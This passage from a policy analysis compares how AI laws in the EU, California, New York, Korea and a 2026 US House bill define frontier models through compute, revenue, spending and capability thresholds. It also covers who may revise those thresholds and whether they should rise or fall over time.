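Loose criteria would also be vulnerable in American courts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and that they now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of major importance.

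According to the National Law Review, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by "knowledge distillation". Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause. The clause probably would not have covered the ten-person firm, because the governor had also negotiated a revenue threshold of $500 million.

### Combining two measures

If a law adds a second condition with "and", it can exempt harmless models but cannot cover any additional dangerous ones. If it adds the condition with "or", it covers additional models, both dangerous and harmless.

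The best-supported combination uses compute as a first filter to determine who must test their models, then uses the test results to determine what happens next, as Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommend. Researchers disagree about using compute alone, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that a threshold based on both compute and evaluation results might improve on the existing options without making anything worse.

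The earlier illustration assumed 165 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, nine of them dangerous. Suppose developers had to run a $50,000 light test on each one, and the tests flagged 30 models, including eight of the nine dangerous ones. The light tests would cost about $8 million, and full assessments of the flagged models, at $5 million each, would cost $150 million. Fully assessing all 81 models above 10^26 FLOP would cost $405 million and would also find eight of the nine dangerous models.

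The saving depends on developers running the light tests honestly. A developer has less reason to avoid testing when the law requires it regardless of the result, but it may still run the tests poorly. Officials should therefore fully assess a few of the models that passed.

This arrangement would miss the distilled model, which used only half as much compute as the lower threshold requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute as a useful "pre-screen" but finds that no existing regime attaches duties to inference compute. Extra inference compute can make a model more capable after it has been tested, so a filter at the training stage needs to be backed by monitoring after release.

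California and New York combine compute with revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, adds spending. As introduced in July, it would put the following conditions on a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending each counted over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
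| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Licensed independent organisations would assess the safety work of companies in the upper tier. Under the bill, a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to be in either tier, so a start-up that spent $10 billion of its investors' money before its first sale would be in neither. Changing "and" to "or" between the two thresholds would put it in the upper tier.

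Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation. They call this a sensible intermediate step towards their own proposal. The hybrid would cover poor security or a saboteur at a large developer, but not the firm with the distilled model.

A law can also combine compute with a test of impact. Korea requires a model to meet both conditions, while in the EU either is effectively enough, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for its impact. A model's impact is often unclear until people use it, so Korea could keep its risk condition but presume that a model above the compute threshold meets it unless the company shows otherwise. The company, which knows the model best, would then have a reason to produce the evidence.

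### Who can change a threshold?

The European Commission must update the EU's threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", according to the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 but ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That ranking is unfortunate because a new compute figure would do little about low-compute distilled models, while better designation criteria might help. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission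 to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since.

California's process is slower. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them. If legislators adopted a January 2027 recommendation that autumn, the change might not take effect until January 2028.

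The federal bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill tells the official to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could not do so under this power, even after concluding that smaller models had become dangerous.

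Korea's government could act quickly once it decided what it wanted, because amending the Enforcement Decree needs no vote in the National Assembly.

### Korea's review and the 2026 bills

The science ministry's working group of academics, industry and civil society began in March 2026. The ministry said some of the opinions it had received on the Act needed further discussion or changes to the Act or the Decree. BSA expects the group to consider whether the compute criterion still fits, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and which companies should have them.

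On 24 August, BSA said the review was continuing. A mid-November report by ZDNet Korea still gave the same three conditions for Article 32, so the review had apparently not changed them by then. BSA's request to delay the Draft Notice until the review ends is reasonable, because the group might recommend something other than compute after a notice built around it had become binding. But the ministry could adopt the reporting rules first, because officials need to hear about serious incidents whichever trigger they choose.

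Members of the National Assembly proposed nine bills of their own to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August, seven had gone to the relevant committee and two were at the public notice stage.

The most relevant bill, proposed on 3 August by Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other members, would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors say the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and too little on managing high-risk models. Their criticism overlooks Article 32, but that article is little help if, as officials said in January, no model meets its conditions.

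The designation bill could cover the distilled model, which Article 32 cannot. Its value would depend on whether officials published criteria and had enough technical staff to find such models. Without published criteria, a Korean developer might not learn of its duties until officials sent it a letter.

On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other members introduced another bill, which covers AI agents. It would require companies to set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This fits the incidents of 2026 well, because an agent with too many permissions can do damage however much compute was used to train it. Others of the nine bills cover topics such as training data, labels on AI output and AI in the workplace, which have little to do with the compute trigger.

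### Should the threshold go up or down?

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise quickly if it were adjusted to match that growth. It would fall if it were adjusted to track a fixed level of ability while methods became three times as efficient each year, because reaching that level would take less and less compute.

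| Policy | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Keep the figure fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Follow a fixed level of ability | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After two years, the highest threshold is 144 times the lowest. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be far above the lowest threshold and far below the highest.

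Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what lawmakers want it to find. A rising threshold keeps officials focused on the newest models, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A falling one continues to cover known abilities as they become cheaper to build, but it also brings in many small developers. The EU's definition favours a rising threshold because it refers to the "most advanced" models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a group that changes over time. Yet the same law tells the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

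Lawmakers could make the threshold move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Officials would not have to keep revising it, but one company's spending could change its competitors' duties. If a developer completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exempt a model trained with about as much compute as Grok-3, even though that model would be no safer than before. Officials would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies rarely publish.

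Raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs also assumes that the newest dangers will keep appearing in those runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that ever-larger pre-training runs made AI development relatively easy to follow, because regulators could track the scarce chips and energy they needed. If developers get more of their gains from other methods, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, a rising threshold could exempt the world's most capable model.

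Officials could raise the compute threshold as new models use more training compute, while using capability tests or designating individual models to cover dangers they already understand. Once they know that a model can break into hospital networks, they can test models trained with less compute for the same ability. These tests need to come first, because raising the threshold to 4 × 10^26 operations before the tests were ready would exempt every model between the old threshold and the new one from the safety duties, including any that had already shown this ability.
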